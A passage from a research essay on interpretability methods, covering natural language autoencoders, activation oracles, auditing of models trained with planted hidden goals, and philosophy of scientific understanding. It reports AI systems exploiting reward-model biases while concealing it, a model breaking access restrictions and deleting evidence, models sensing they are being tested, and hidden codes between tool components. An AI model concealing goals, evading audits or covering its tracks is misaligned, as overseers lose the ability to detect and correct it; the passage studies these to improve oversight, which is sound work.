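Two tools that make exactly the same errors are no better than one, and even a little copying between them removes much of the benefit of using both. Researchers could estimate the overlap by running both tools on networks known to have no hidden goal. If each tool raises a false alarm on 10% of these networks, both would do so on 1% if their errors were independent, but on 5.5% if one tool copied the other's result half the time.

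Interpretability methods often have more in common than their names suggest. EAP and EAP-IG both rely on gradients, and autoencoders with different seeds have the same training objective. Several checks of one finding can also share a fault, as another of Yavuz's experiments shows. Setting 12 neurons in a small model to zero reduced its preference for the right capital city by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The result held for reworded questions and for new ones, but all of these checks also set neurons to zero. When Yavuz instead replaced the neurons' values with those from other questions, the preference barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so they probably carried no information about any particular city.

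Methods can also agree on something too general to be useful. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and perceptrons were highly consistent for each task, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as removing the task's own. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent.

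A result that Yavuz cites gives the Dallas finding better support. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through individual neurons and found small sets that encode the intermediate steps in questions about cities, states and capitals. They could change the answer by manipulating these neurons. They used no transcoder, so a fault in the transcoder's dictionary can't explain why both teams found an intermediate step. But both methods represent the computation mainly through perceptrons, so they could miss the same thing in the attention layers.

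### Dealing with the ties that remain

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend this and other *explanatory virtues* for interpretability. They start from a real case in which two research teams published apparently valid but inconsistent explanations of the same model. They also value explanations that unify many observations and are hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve the balance between accuracy and complexity.

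Which explanation is simpler depends on how researchers measure simplicity. Suppose one explanation uses a single feature from a dictionary of a million, and another uses two features from a dictionary of a thousand. The first is simpler if researchers count features, but the two are about equal if they measure description length, because identifying one entry in a million takes about 20 bits and identifying each of two entries in a thousand takes about 10.

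Ayonrinde and Jaburi find *compact proofs* the most promising method. It turns an explanation of a network into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value. A better explanation gives a higher guaranteed accuracy, a shorter proof, or both. Trying every input would prove the exact accuracy, but the proof would be extremely long. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that nobody knew how to get useful guarantees for much larger models this way.

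The virtues can't always decide between explanations that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that {A} and {B} are mirror images, so no rule that treats the two components alike can choose between them. Simplicity is also a doubtful guide to what a trained network does, since ordinary training doesn't require a network to do a job in only one way. In the Dallas case, two-step reasoning alone would be a simpler explanation, but Lindsey and colleagues found both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

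Ayonrinde and Jaburi also discuss *completeness*, which is a better criterion for this problem. It requires that removing the same parts from the circuit and from the model have similar effects. The circuit {A} fails this test because removing A leaves nothing that works in the circuit but does no harm to the network.

Another response is to report every explanation that fits. When ordinary runs are the only evidence in the example with A and B, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends saying that either pathway suffices. Nobody could use a list of 45,000 explanations, but researchers can report what the explanations have in common and where they differ. The differences also suggest what to test next. {A} and {B} predict the same result for every ordinary run but different results when someone removes A, so the next test would be to remove A. Reporting every explanation that fits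 seems the best default, although researchers can report only the ones they have found. A search with a penalty for overlap, like the one by Chen and colleagues, would help them find more.

Some philosophers would deny that one of the explanations has to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the opposite, *realist* view that a network that generalises has a unique "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They consider an explanation faithful to the extent that it matches the network's activations at every layer, not only its outputs.

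They defend this with a version of the *no-miracles argument*, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Similarly, if an explanation accurately predicts what happens at each layer of a network, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for the explanation to be wrong. This is a good reason to take such an explanation seriously, but if two incompatible explanations predict the activations equally well, the argument supports both. Their strict standard does rule out {A}, though, because {A} predicts nothing about B.

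*Pragmatists* judge explanations by how well they help people predict and control a network, so they can accept several at once. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view, but adds that once researchers have fixed the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error, which explanation does best is an objective matter.

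The dispute matters less than one might expect for most interpretability findings. The two versions of mechanics predict the same result for every experiment, so physicists can use whichever is more convenient. But {A} and {B} predict different results for an experiment that anyone with access to the network could run. A pragmatist who wants to switch off a harmful behaviour has as much reason as a realist to run that experiment, because deleting A would leave the behaviour intact.

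## Interpretability tools that are themselves large models

Interpretability tools produce far more output than people can read, and someone has to read it before researchers can test or compare explanations. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or other things that don't matter for safety. Researchers therefore leave more and more of the reading to language models. This saves a great deal of work, but the people deciding what to believe about the target model must then rely on another opaque network.

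Anthropic also tried to reduce the amount of reading by averaging activations over a whole turn of conversation before training a sparse autoencoder on them. In one example, a model wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The strongest features of an ordinary autoencoder concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the averaged one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. But averaging loses detail. A language model picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time from the averaged features, and 95% of the time from ordinary ones.

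### Automatic labels

A language model wrote the labels that Heap and colleagues compared in trained and randomized networks, and each label was scored on how well it predicted where its feature was active. Šekrst and Geld trace this procedure to OpenAI researchers who applied it to neurons in GPT-2 in 2023. Those researchers warned that the score can't distinguish a label for what a neuron does from a label for something correlated with it. If every passage about Texas in the sample also mentioned oil, "oil" and "Texas" would score equally well.

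The scores also depend on the setup. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post for the feature-browsing website Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin (2026) say that people choose the labelling prompt's wording and data largely by feel, and that scoring costs even more than labelling.

### Activation oracles

A feature's label is the same wherever the feature appears, but investigators often want to know what a model represents at a particular moment. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a model fine-tuned to give clues about a secret word without saying it, in which the oracle correctly named the word, "tree". The paper also reports that oracles improved consistently as their training data became more varied.

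An oracle can give a correct answer without having found what the researcher was looking for. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. Suppose a researcher asks whether the target model has noticed that a user is angry. The oracle could recover the user's words and recognise the anger from them, even if the target model had not noticed it.

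The question can also prompt the oracle to make something up. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle why a model had given an answer about bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

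### Agents that run whole investigations

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each component did in circuits that other researchers had already found. The agent proposed hypotheses and chose its own experiments, including activation patching, and used its tools about 14 times per component. On six tasks that human experts had analysed, its explanations appeared competitive with theirs.

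The comparison was less informative than it looked. Claude could recite the attention heads in the GPT-2 circuit for the two-name task, and their roles, from memory without running any experiments. To test whether the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the results were scrambled, so it must have been using the evidence, though memory may have helped it cope with smaller amounts of noise. A model that was given a fixed set of results and couldn't choose experiments did about as well as the agent.

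The published answers were not always right either. Experts had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but it attended most to that token in only 42% of 150 ordinary passages. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a check that doesn't rely on published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On four of the five tasks they tried, groupings of heads that did better on this check also tended to agree more with the experts.

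### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, which describes activations without needing a question. It consists of two modified copies of the target model. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* reads this description and tries to recover the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared error,

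$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's description of it, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the error is smaller.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

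$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar{h}$. If that guess had an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder had an error of 0.15, the score would be $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

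This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, and trained both parts on the resulting summaries. They then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its initial behaviour. The descriptions read like reports of thoughts partly because the verbalizer learned from another model's guesses about thoughts.

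The method is also expensive. A description can take 500 tokens for a single activation, so researchers can only sample from a long transcript.

### Following a description to a cause

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to check the descriptions in their case studies. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They scaled the difference between the two and added it to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect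 on Opus 4.6 but worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the change may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions showed that even numbers would be rewarded, and it nearly always gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting difference to the model's activations, it gave more odd numbers than after a random change to them. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

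The most convincing case involved a real fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples. Anyone with access to the data could recognise these examples as faulty without trusting the autoencoder. Retraining the model without them would be a stronger test of whether they caused the behaviour.

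Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, doubt that the tool was needed to form such hypotheses. They described four of the published behaviours to two older Claude models, whose training data predated the paper, and asked for possible causes. For every behaviour, both models named the published cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The tool's descriptions may still have saved effort by pointing to one cause among several, but an auditor could have listed the right cause without them.

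### How often the descriptions are wrong

The descriptions often contain false claims about the target model's input text. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check such claims and found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. More training didn't reduce the rate of false claims, even though deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one.

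Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran a stricter test on an autoencoder released for the open model Qwen 2.5 7B. He changed 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions, one at a time, to false alternatives and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of the claims, though the true share could be higher because the test is not very sensitive. Hiding content words made the reconstruction much worse, but paraphrasing had little effect, so the reconstruction score seems to come mostly from the gist of a description.

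In an artificial setting where he knew the content of every activation, Dingeto found that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed *private codes*. They used false statements as signals to each other, as if "he sold apples" meant that it was raining. A separately trained reconstructor couldn't use most of these signals, though it still relied on the true claims.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and found little sign of any. But these changes preserve meaning, so they might miss a code made of false statements. For example, if a description mentioned apples to stand for rain, the French word for apples could stand for rain just as well. Testing the descriptions with an independent reconstructor would be more informative.

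In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the verbalizer's training so that it learns to help predict the whole range of activations compatible with a description, rather than a single activation. In three families of open models, this limited the growth of false claims during training without making the descriptions less useful.

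Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model as a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones in the autoencoder's descriptions. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, but using it only at the end made claims about the text substantially more accurate. The judge was instructed not to reward or penalise claims it couldn't check, such as those about the target model's inner state, so the claims that matter most in a safety investigation got no direct correction.

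Bazzani and Mossing also built tests with known answers. Qwen3 8B guessed when a book was written, or a writer's native language, more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. This is good evidence that the descriptions can bring out information the model has but doesn't report well when asked. But better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more useful description. With longer training, reconstruction kept improving while scores fell on both the book test and a test of whether descriptions mention a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem.

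### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score could never have provided such a guarantee. Suppose the verbalizer describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part helps the reconstructor identify the activation, but it may not need the second part, which explains what the activation does. If so, replacing the explanation with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would leave the score unchanged. Even if the explanation does affect the reconstruction, the score rewards the verbalizer for bringing the reconstruction closer to the original activation, whether or not the explanation is true.

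Deleting claims showed that false claims about a related topic helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did, as one would expect if the score measures closeness to the activation rather than truth. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test explanations of what a state does.

The argument is right about the score, but, as Šekrst and Geld largely accept, it doesn't undermine the best case studies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions to form hypotheses and check them in other ways, rather than treating reconstruction as proof. The training data behind the Russian replies would be faulty even if the score were meaningless. The objection matters most where no other check is available, which includes many of the cases the tool is meant for. Bazzani and Mossing mention an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that broke through access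 restrictions and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented this as an attempt to avoid detection, but the transcript can show only that the model removed the evidence, not why.

Šekrst and Geld propose editing the explanatory part of a description. If the reconstruction stays the same, researchers should mark that part as unverified. If it changes, they can apply the difference to the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. This would take little effort and improve on current practice, but a successful test would still be ambiguous. As Šekrst and Geld say of the experiment with rewards and penalties, the edit may act like a new instruction to the model. Success would then show that the model responds to this content, but not that the original activation contained the belief described.

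### Unspoken awareness of being tested

AI companies test models in invented scenarios, and a model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer who was going to shut it down. It declined without mentioning a test, but a description of one of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

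Nobody can observe directly whether the model believed this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that should make such a belief more or less likely. They described activations at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement, gives these rates:

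| Transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

The control conversations are essential because 50 descriptions per transcript give many chances for a false alarm. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning an evaluation by mistake, about 5% of transcripts ($1 - 0.999^{50}$) would count as aware. The rate in ordinary conversations suggests that such mistakes are rarer than that, although they may be more common in test transcripts.

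The measure also rose and fell when the researchers added or subtracted a direction associated with being tested, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting could behave the same way. Formatting seems an unlikely explanation for the result of adding the direction, because the text stayed the same. But the researchers derived that direction from prompts saying that the model was being tested, so the experiment shows that the verbalizer can detect this idea when researchers add it, not that the model had believed it on its own.

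### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described a problem he called the *experimenters' regress*, which can arise whenever an instrument is the only way to observe something. A good instrument gives the right results, but if people can learn the right results only from a good instrument, they can't establish either one first. This reasoning is circular, unlike the endless chain of reliable methods that worried Durán and Formanek.

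Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves. In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them, but other groups built detectors and found nothing. Whether their detectors were good depended on whether there were waves strong enough to detect, which was the question they were built to answer. Physicists tried to settle the matter by calibrating the detectors with pulses of known energy. Collins pointed out that this works only if the pulses are enough like gravitational waves, and nobody had yet observed one to compare them with.

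The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results anyway. For example, Weber had reported matching signals from two detectors when the recordings he compared were about four hours apart. A method that finds a signal where there can't be one is unreliable, whatever the truth about gravitational waves. Tests on null networks can expose a bad interpretability tool in the same way, but they don't show that a tool will find a hidden goal when there is one.

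### Planted goals as calibration

To test for that, researchers train a model to have a known hidden goal, which serves the same purpose as the pulses Weber's critics used. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study described 52 supposed biases in *reward models*, the models that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent then investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

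According to Anthropic, agents with a natural language autoencoder identified the model's goal in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, while agents with other tools did so in less than 3%. Researchers already knew the goal, so they could compare the tools fairly. Agents with the autoencoder still missed the goal in at least 85% of attempts, so an equally sensitive search that found nothing would hardly reduce suspicion of a model.

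The researchers also had guidance on which layer to use, which an auditor investigating an unknown goal would lack. They trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases. When they instead used a layer two-thirds of the way through, as they had for their main autoencoders on the three Claude models, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

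### Do planted goals resemble unplanned ones?

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a behaviour is trained into a model affects how easily tools can find it. They trained 61 small models to believe false facts about baking, prefer Italian food, or mention submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods for each behaviour, adjusted so that the models showed it about equally often.

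The tools' success depended strongly on the training method. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on examples of it. When Szablewski and colleagues added the behaviour during an earlier, more varied stage of training, it was often harder to find. It was generally much harder still to find in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. Detection rates for planted goals therefore depend partly on the planting method, and nobody knows which method most resembles how an unplanned goal would arise. These models have only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect could differ in larger ones.

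Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts when two values were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". An AI agent had to predict whether such changes to a prompt would affect the model's behaviour. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, the agent did no better with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone.

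They think planted behaviours are easier because they leave something conspicuous in the activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. In the unplanned cases, the cause was usually in the prompt already, and the agent needed to know how it affected the answer. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated such a connection for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. This is a strong reason to be cautious about using results from planted goals to predict success elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the tools would miss an unplanned hidden goal. Such a goal might also leave unusual content in the activations, and the agent wasn't allowed to intervene on the model.

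In models with planted goals, as in those with InterpBench's planted circuits, researchers can check a tool without circular reasoning because they know the answer without using the tool. Extending the result to an ordinary commercial model requires the assumption Collins questioned, that the calibration signal (here, the planted goal) is enough like the real one. Researchers can make this assumption more plausible by planting goals in many different ways and reporting the worst detection rate along with the average.

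They could also keep a record of faults that arose by accident and that someone later traced by other means, as with the Russian replies. Such cases are closer to what auditors are looking for. The record would have to include faults the tool missed and descriptions that didn't lead to a fault, because a record of successes alone would show only that the tool sometimes works.

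## Whether understanding gained through tools is understanding

Suppose an interpretability tool finds planted circuits, gives no positive results on null networks and detects most planted goals. An auditor would then have good reason to believe the tool's findings about a new model, but might not understand the model.

Toon's *Where is the understanding?* illustrates the difference between knowing an explanation and understanding it with two people watching a plane take off. Barbara is an aeronautical engineer. Tom knows the relevant principle about air pressure but can't work out how it applies to the wing. If an expert told him that a difference in pressure lifts the plane, he would be right to believe it, but only Barbara could say what would happen if the wings were flat.

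Trust without understanding is often enough for scientists. Doboszewski and Elder see little need for interpretable machine learning in black hole imaging when independent checks are available. Interpretability researchers can't take the same view of their own work, because they are trying to explain how a network works.

### What understanding requires

Philosophers disagree about what Barbara has that Tom lacks. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, condenses several accounts into conditions that most of their defenders could accept. To understand why something happened, a person must:

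- have an explanation, which is an argument that leads to the event, leaves out irrelevant information, and does something more, such as citing a law, a cause or a mechanism
- have one that is correct, at least in central respects
- accept it
- have good reasons for accepting it
- be able to draw inferences from it

The philosopher Alison Hills spells out the last condition as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why $p$ happened can follow another person's explanation, put it in their own words, and infer $p$ from its cause $q$. They can also infer what would follow from a slightly different cause, and work out what would have caused a slightly different result. Tom could perhaps repeat the expert's explanation, but he couldn't work out what would happen if the wing had a different shape.

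Henk de Regt holds that understanding requires an explanation based on an *intelligible* theory, one whose consequences scientists can recognise in outline without exact calculation. The physicist Richard Feynman similarly said he understood an equation if he could work out what its solution was like without solving it.

On a third account, understanding is the ability to answer "what if" questions correctly. In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski develop this account from James Woodward's theory that explanations show what would have happened if things had been different. The more such questions a person can answer, and the more precisely, the more they understand. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski don't require any particular experience or state of mind, because people judge whether others understand something by watching what they can do.

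On one view, an explanation always answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". Its "Texas" features are a good explanation of why it answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". The features for naming a capital matter more in explaining why it answered "Austin" rather than "Houston", since both cities are in Texas. A person might understand one of these contrasts and not the other.

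### The case that opaque tools can give understanding

In his 2004 book on computational science, *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys argued that computers extend human mathematical abilities as telescopes extend eyesight. But he also warned that opacity can leave scientists with less understanding, because they usually understand a model by breaking it into steps they can accept one at a time.

*Surprised by a Nanowire* (Lenhard, 2005) argues that simulations offer a different kind of understanding. In 1990, the physicist Uzi Landman and colleagues simulated a nickel tip touching a sheet of gold. When they withdrew the tip, a wire of gold atoms a few billionths of a metre wide formed behind it. They were astonished, although they had programmed the physical laws themselves. Experiments confirmed the effect some years later.

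In another simulation, Landman's team studied a lubricant squeezed into a tiny gap between two sliding surfaces. The molecules formed ordered layers, which increased the friction. When the researchers made the width of the gap oscillate, the layers broke up and the friction fell. They could not have derived this behavior from quantum theory by hand, but they learned to get the result they wanted by varying the conditions. Lenhard calls this *pragmatic understanding*. Scientists develop a feeling for how the model behaves and learn to control it, though it remains opaque to them.

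According to Beisbart, the philosopher Julie Jebeile has observed that visualizations can help researchers use opaque simulations to explain things. Landman's team, for example, coloured the molecules by where they started, so that anyone could see them leave the gap. An attribution graph has a similar role in interpretability, since nobody could take in the same information as a list of numbers.

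Toon goes further and argues that understanding can extend beyond a person's head. Most people can't multiply 567 by 843 mentally, but they can do it in small steps with pen and paper. Some philosophers regard the paper as part of the thinking. In Toon's view, scientists who grasp a connection by working with a diagram or a physical model may likewise understand it only together with that object.

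In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner defend using neural networks to study the brain against the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta. She argues that neuroscientists who choose networks over simpler models gain accuracy but lose understanding. Crook and Kästner think she confuses understanding a model with understanding something *through* a model. In their view, a person grasps a phenomenon to the extent that they can roughly predict it, answer a wide range of questions about it, and control it or at least describe how to.

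They imagine a system with five factors. Bob uses a simple model with two of them and understands it perfectly. Alice uses a better model with all five, but she makes mistakes and always leaves out the fifth factor. To put numbers on this, suppose the true rule is

$$y = 0.8a + 0.9b + 0.7c + 0.2d + 0.1e$$

and Bob's model is $a + b$. If every factor is 10, the true answer is 27. Bob predicts 20, and Alice, if she gets her arithmetic right, predicts 26. If $c$ then rises to 20, the true answer is 34. Alice predicts 33, but Bob still predicts 20, because his model doesn't contain $c$. Alice understands her model less well than Bob understands his, but she understands the system better.

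Crook and Kästner add that scientists rarely understand anything complex through a single model. They draw on a shared store of models, graphs, diagrams and written explanations, and each item limits how they can reasonably interpret the others. In one example, researchers trained networks on a memory task, some with short-term changes in connection strength and some without. The networks with these changes coped better with damage, and their activity was closer to recordings from primate brains. The evidence about memory came from the networks and the recordings together.

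What researchers know about the Dallas prompt is likewise spread over the attribution graph, the swap experiment and another team's work on individual neurons.

### The case against

Being able to control a language model is not enough to understand it. If software could steer a model towards any answer, an operator could type in the Dallas prompt and ask for "Sacramento", and the software would find a change to the activations that produces it. The operator could do this without knowing that the model contains anything like a "Texas" feature.

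Lenhard could reply that pragmatic understanding takes experience. Landman's team tried many conditions and learned which ones reduced friction, whereas the operator has learned nothing that would help with the next prompt. This reply is fair, but it makes the ability to foresee results the important part. Lenhard also accepts that theoretical explanations are better where scientists can get them.

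Beisbart considers someone who has run a weather-predicting network so often that they can guess what it will do. He grants that this person may understand something about how weather phenomena are connected, but not *why* a storm occurred, because none of their guesses is based on an explanation. If the person could consult the network for every "what if" question, he says, any understanding would belong to the person and the computer together, and the original question was about the person alone.

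The example of pen and paper doesn't settle the matter, because someone doing long multiplication can check every line and notice a mistake. An operator who asks an opaque tool what would happen if a feature were inactive gets an answer but can't see whether it makes sense. Contrary to Toon's view, it seems more accurate to say that the operator has access to understanding, or perhaps only to correct answers. The distinction matters in practice because the operator and the tool together can't detect their mistakes unless one of them can.

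Kuorikoski and Ylikoski regard scientific understanding as essentially collective, made up of what a community can do. A community in which one person can train transcoders, another can label features and a third can run interventions still needs someone who can put the results together, just as the human computers of the French Revolution depended on a mathematician who knew what each step was for.

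People also often overestimate how detailed and deep their understanding is, according to psychological research cited by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski. Ylikoski argues in his chapter *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* that scientists do this too. In *Simulation and the Sense of Understanding*, Kuorikoski (2009) argues that debates about simulation often confuse real understanding with the feeling of it, and he wants explicit criteria instead of appeals to the feeling.

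Interpretability researchers have particular reason to worry about this illusion, because their tools produce output that feels like an explanation. A diagram with arrows from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" is easy to accept because it matches how a person might reason. A natural language autoencoder's paragraphs are even easier to accept because they read like someone's thoughts.

### Understanding the world and understanding the network

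Most philosophers who debate whether neural networks provide understanding are asking whether scientists can use a network to understand something else, such as diseases, the climate or the brain.

Emily Sullivan is optimistic that people can gain understanding from opaque models. She argues that opacity matters less than *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. As Oh explains, she separates three questions: how the model works, how something in the world could happen, and how it actually happens. To get from a possible explanation to the actual one, scientists need evidence about the world, but they don't need a complete account of how the model works.

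*Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling* (Verreault-Julien, 2023) describes a case that fits this view fairly well. Biologists wanted to know which colours are hardest to spot in a forest, but there were more than 16 million to test. They measured how quickly people found some of them, trained a network to predict the rest, and checked 25 of its predictions with human subjects. The results suggest why tigers can be orange. Many of their prey can't tell red from green, so an orange tiger looks green to them. This is only a possible explanation, since the network can't show how tigers evolved. But the check with human subjects supports it even if no one knows how the network works.

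Beisbart replies that a strong link isn't enough to explain anything. One of Sullivan's examples is Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from medical records. Even if its predictions are excellent, a doctor who reads one doesn't know why the patient has the disease. The network may be tracking a cause or only something correlated with it. Beisbart's main objection is that scientists usually don't know whether the network contains an explanation at all, so they have no explanation to accept or draw inferences from. By contrast, they know that a climate simulation contains the laws of fluid flow.

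Beisbart discusses one network that did contain an explanation. In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the motions of bodies in the solar system and showed that it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. But they had built two of Newton's other laws into it and had designed its connections to represent forces. He describes this as "explanation in, explanation out".

He also accepts that scientists can learn about causes by running a network several times. Climate researchers ran one machine learning model with and without the human influence on the Earth's energy balance, and it reproduced the observed warming only with that influence. This suggests that human influence is a partial cause of the warming, provided nothing else relevant changed at the same time. Researchers can establish that only if they already know a good deal about the climate.

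The debate looks different when the network itself is the thing to be understood. Crook and Kästner point out that their signs of grasp apply to models too, if a model is what someone wants to explain. But several of the arguments change:

- **Sullivan's defence of opaque models no longer helps.** She can leave aside how a network works because her scientists are asking about something else. Interpretability researchers are asking exactly how the network works.
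- **The uncertain link moves.** It now runs from the replacement model to the target model. Researchers can test this link by intervening on the target model, whereas changing a medical record doesn't change the patient.
- **Part of Beisbart's objection disappears.** Nobody knows whether a weather network contains the causes of a storm, but the causes of a language model's answer are certainly among its own operations and its input. The doubt is whether any description of them is both accurate and short enough for a person to use.

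Researchers' existing concepts still limit what they can recognise in a model. They recognised a group of features as "Texas" because they already knew about Texas and expected a state to be the intermediate step. If a model solved a problem in a way no human had thought of, researchers might find the right features without being able to describe them.

The original debate also applies to the tools. An auditor who uses an activation oracle learns about a target model through a second opaque network, much as a meteorologist might use such a network to learn about a storm. Sullivan's view suggests that the auditor could learn a lot if the oracle is well tested. Beisbart's view suggests that the auditor would still not understand why the target model behaved as it did, unless the oracle's answer contained an explanation the auditor could check and use.

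### Looking for signs of understanding

If feelings of understanding are unreliable, researchers need something to measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour one measure, *compact proofs*. Suppose a network receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to pick the largest. Without knowing how it works, researchers would have to try all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) inputs to prove how often it is right. If they discover that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it, they can base a proof on how strongly each number outweighs each smaller one, which takes $64 \times 63/2 = 2{,}016$ comparisons, and assume the worst about everything else.

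Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies for 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers, then compared the lengths of the proofs with the accuracy they guaranteed. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that were more faithful to the network gave better guarantees.

Assuming the worst weakens what a proof can guarantee, though. If a proof ignores 20 small effects, each of which could shift a score by 0.1 in either direction, it has to allow for a total shift of 2. If the effects were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.45. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of such unexplained errors as a key obstacle, and it is likely to get worse in larger networks.

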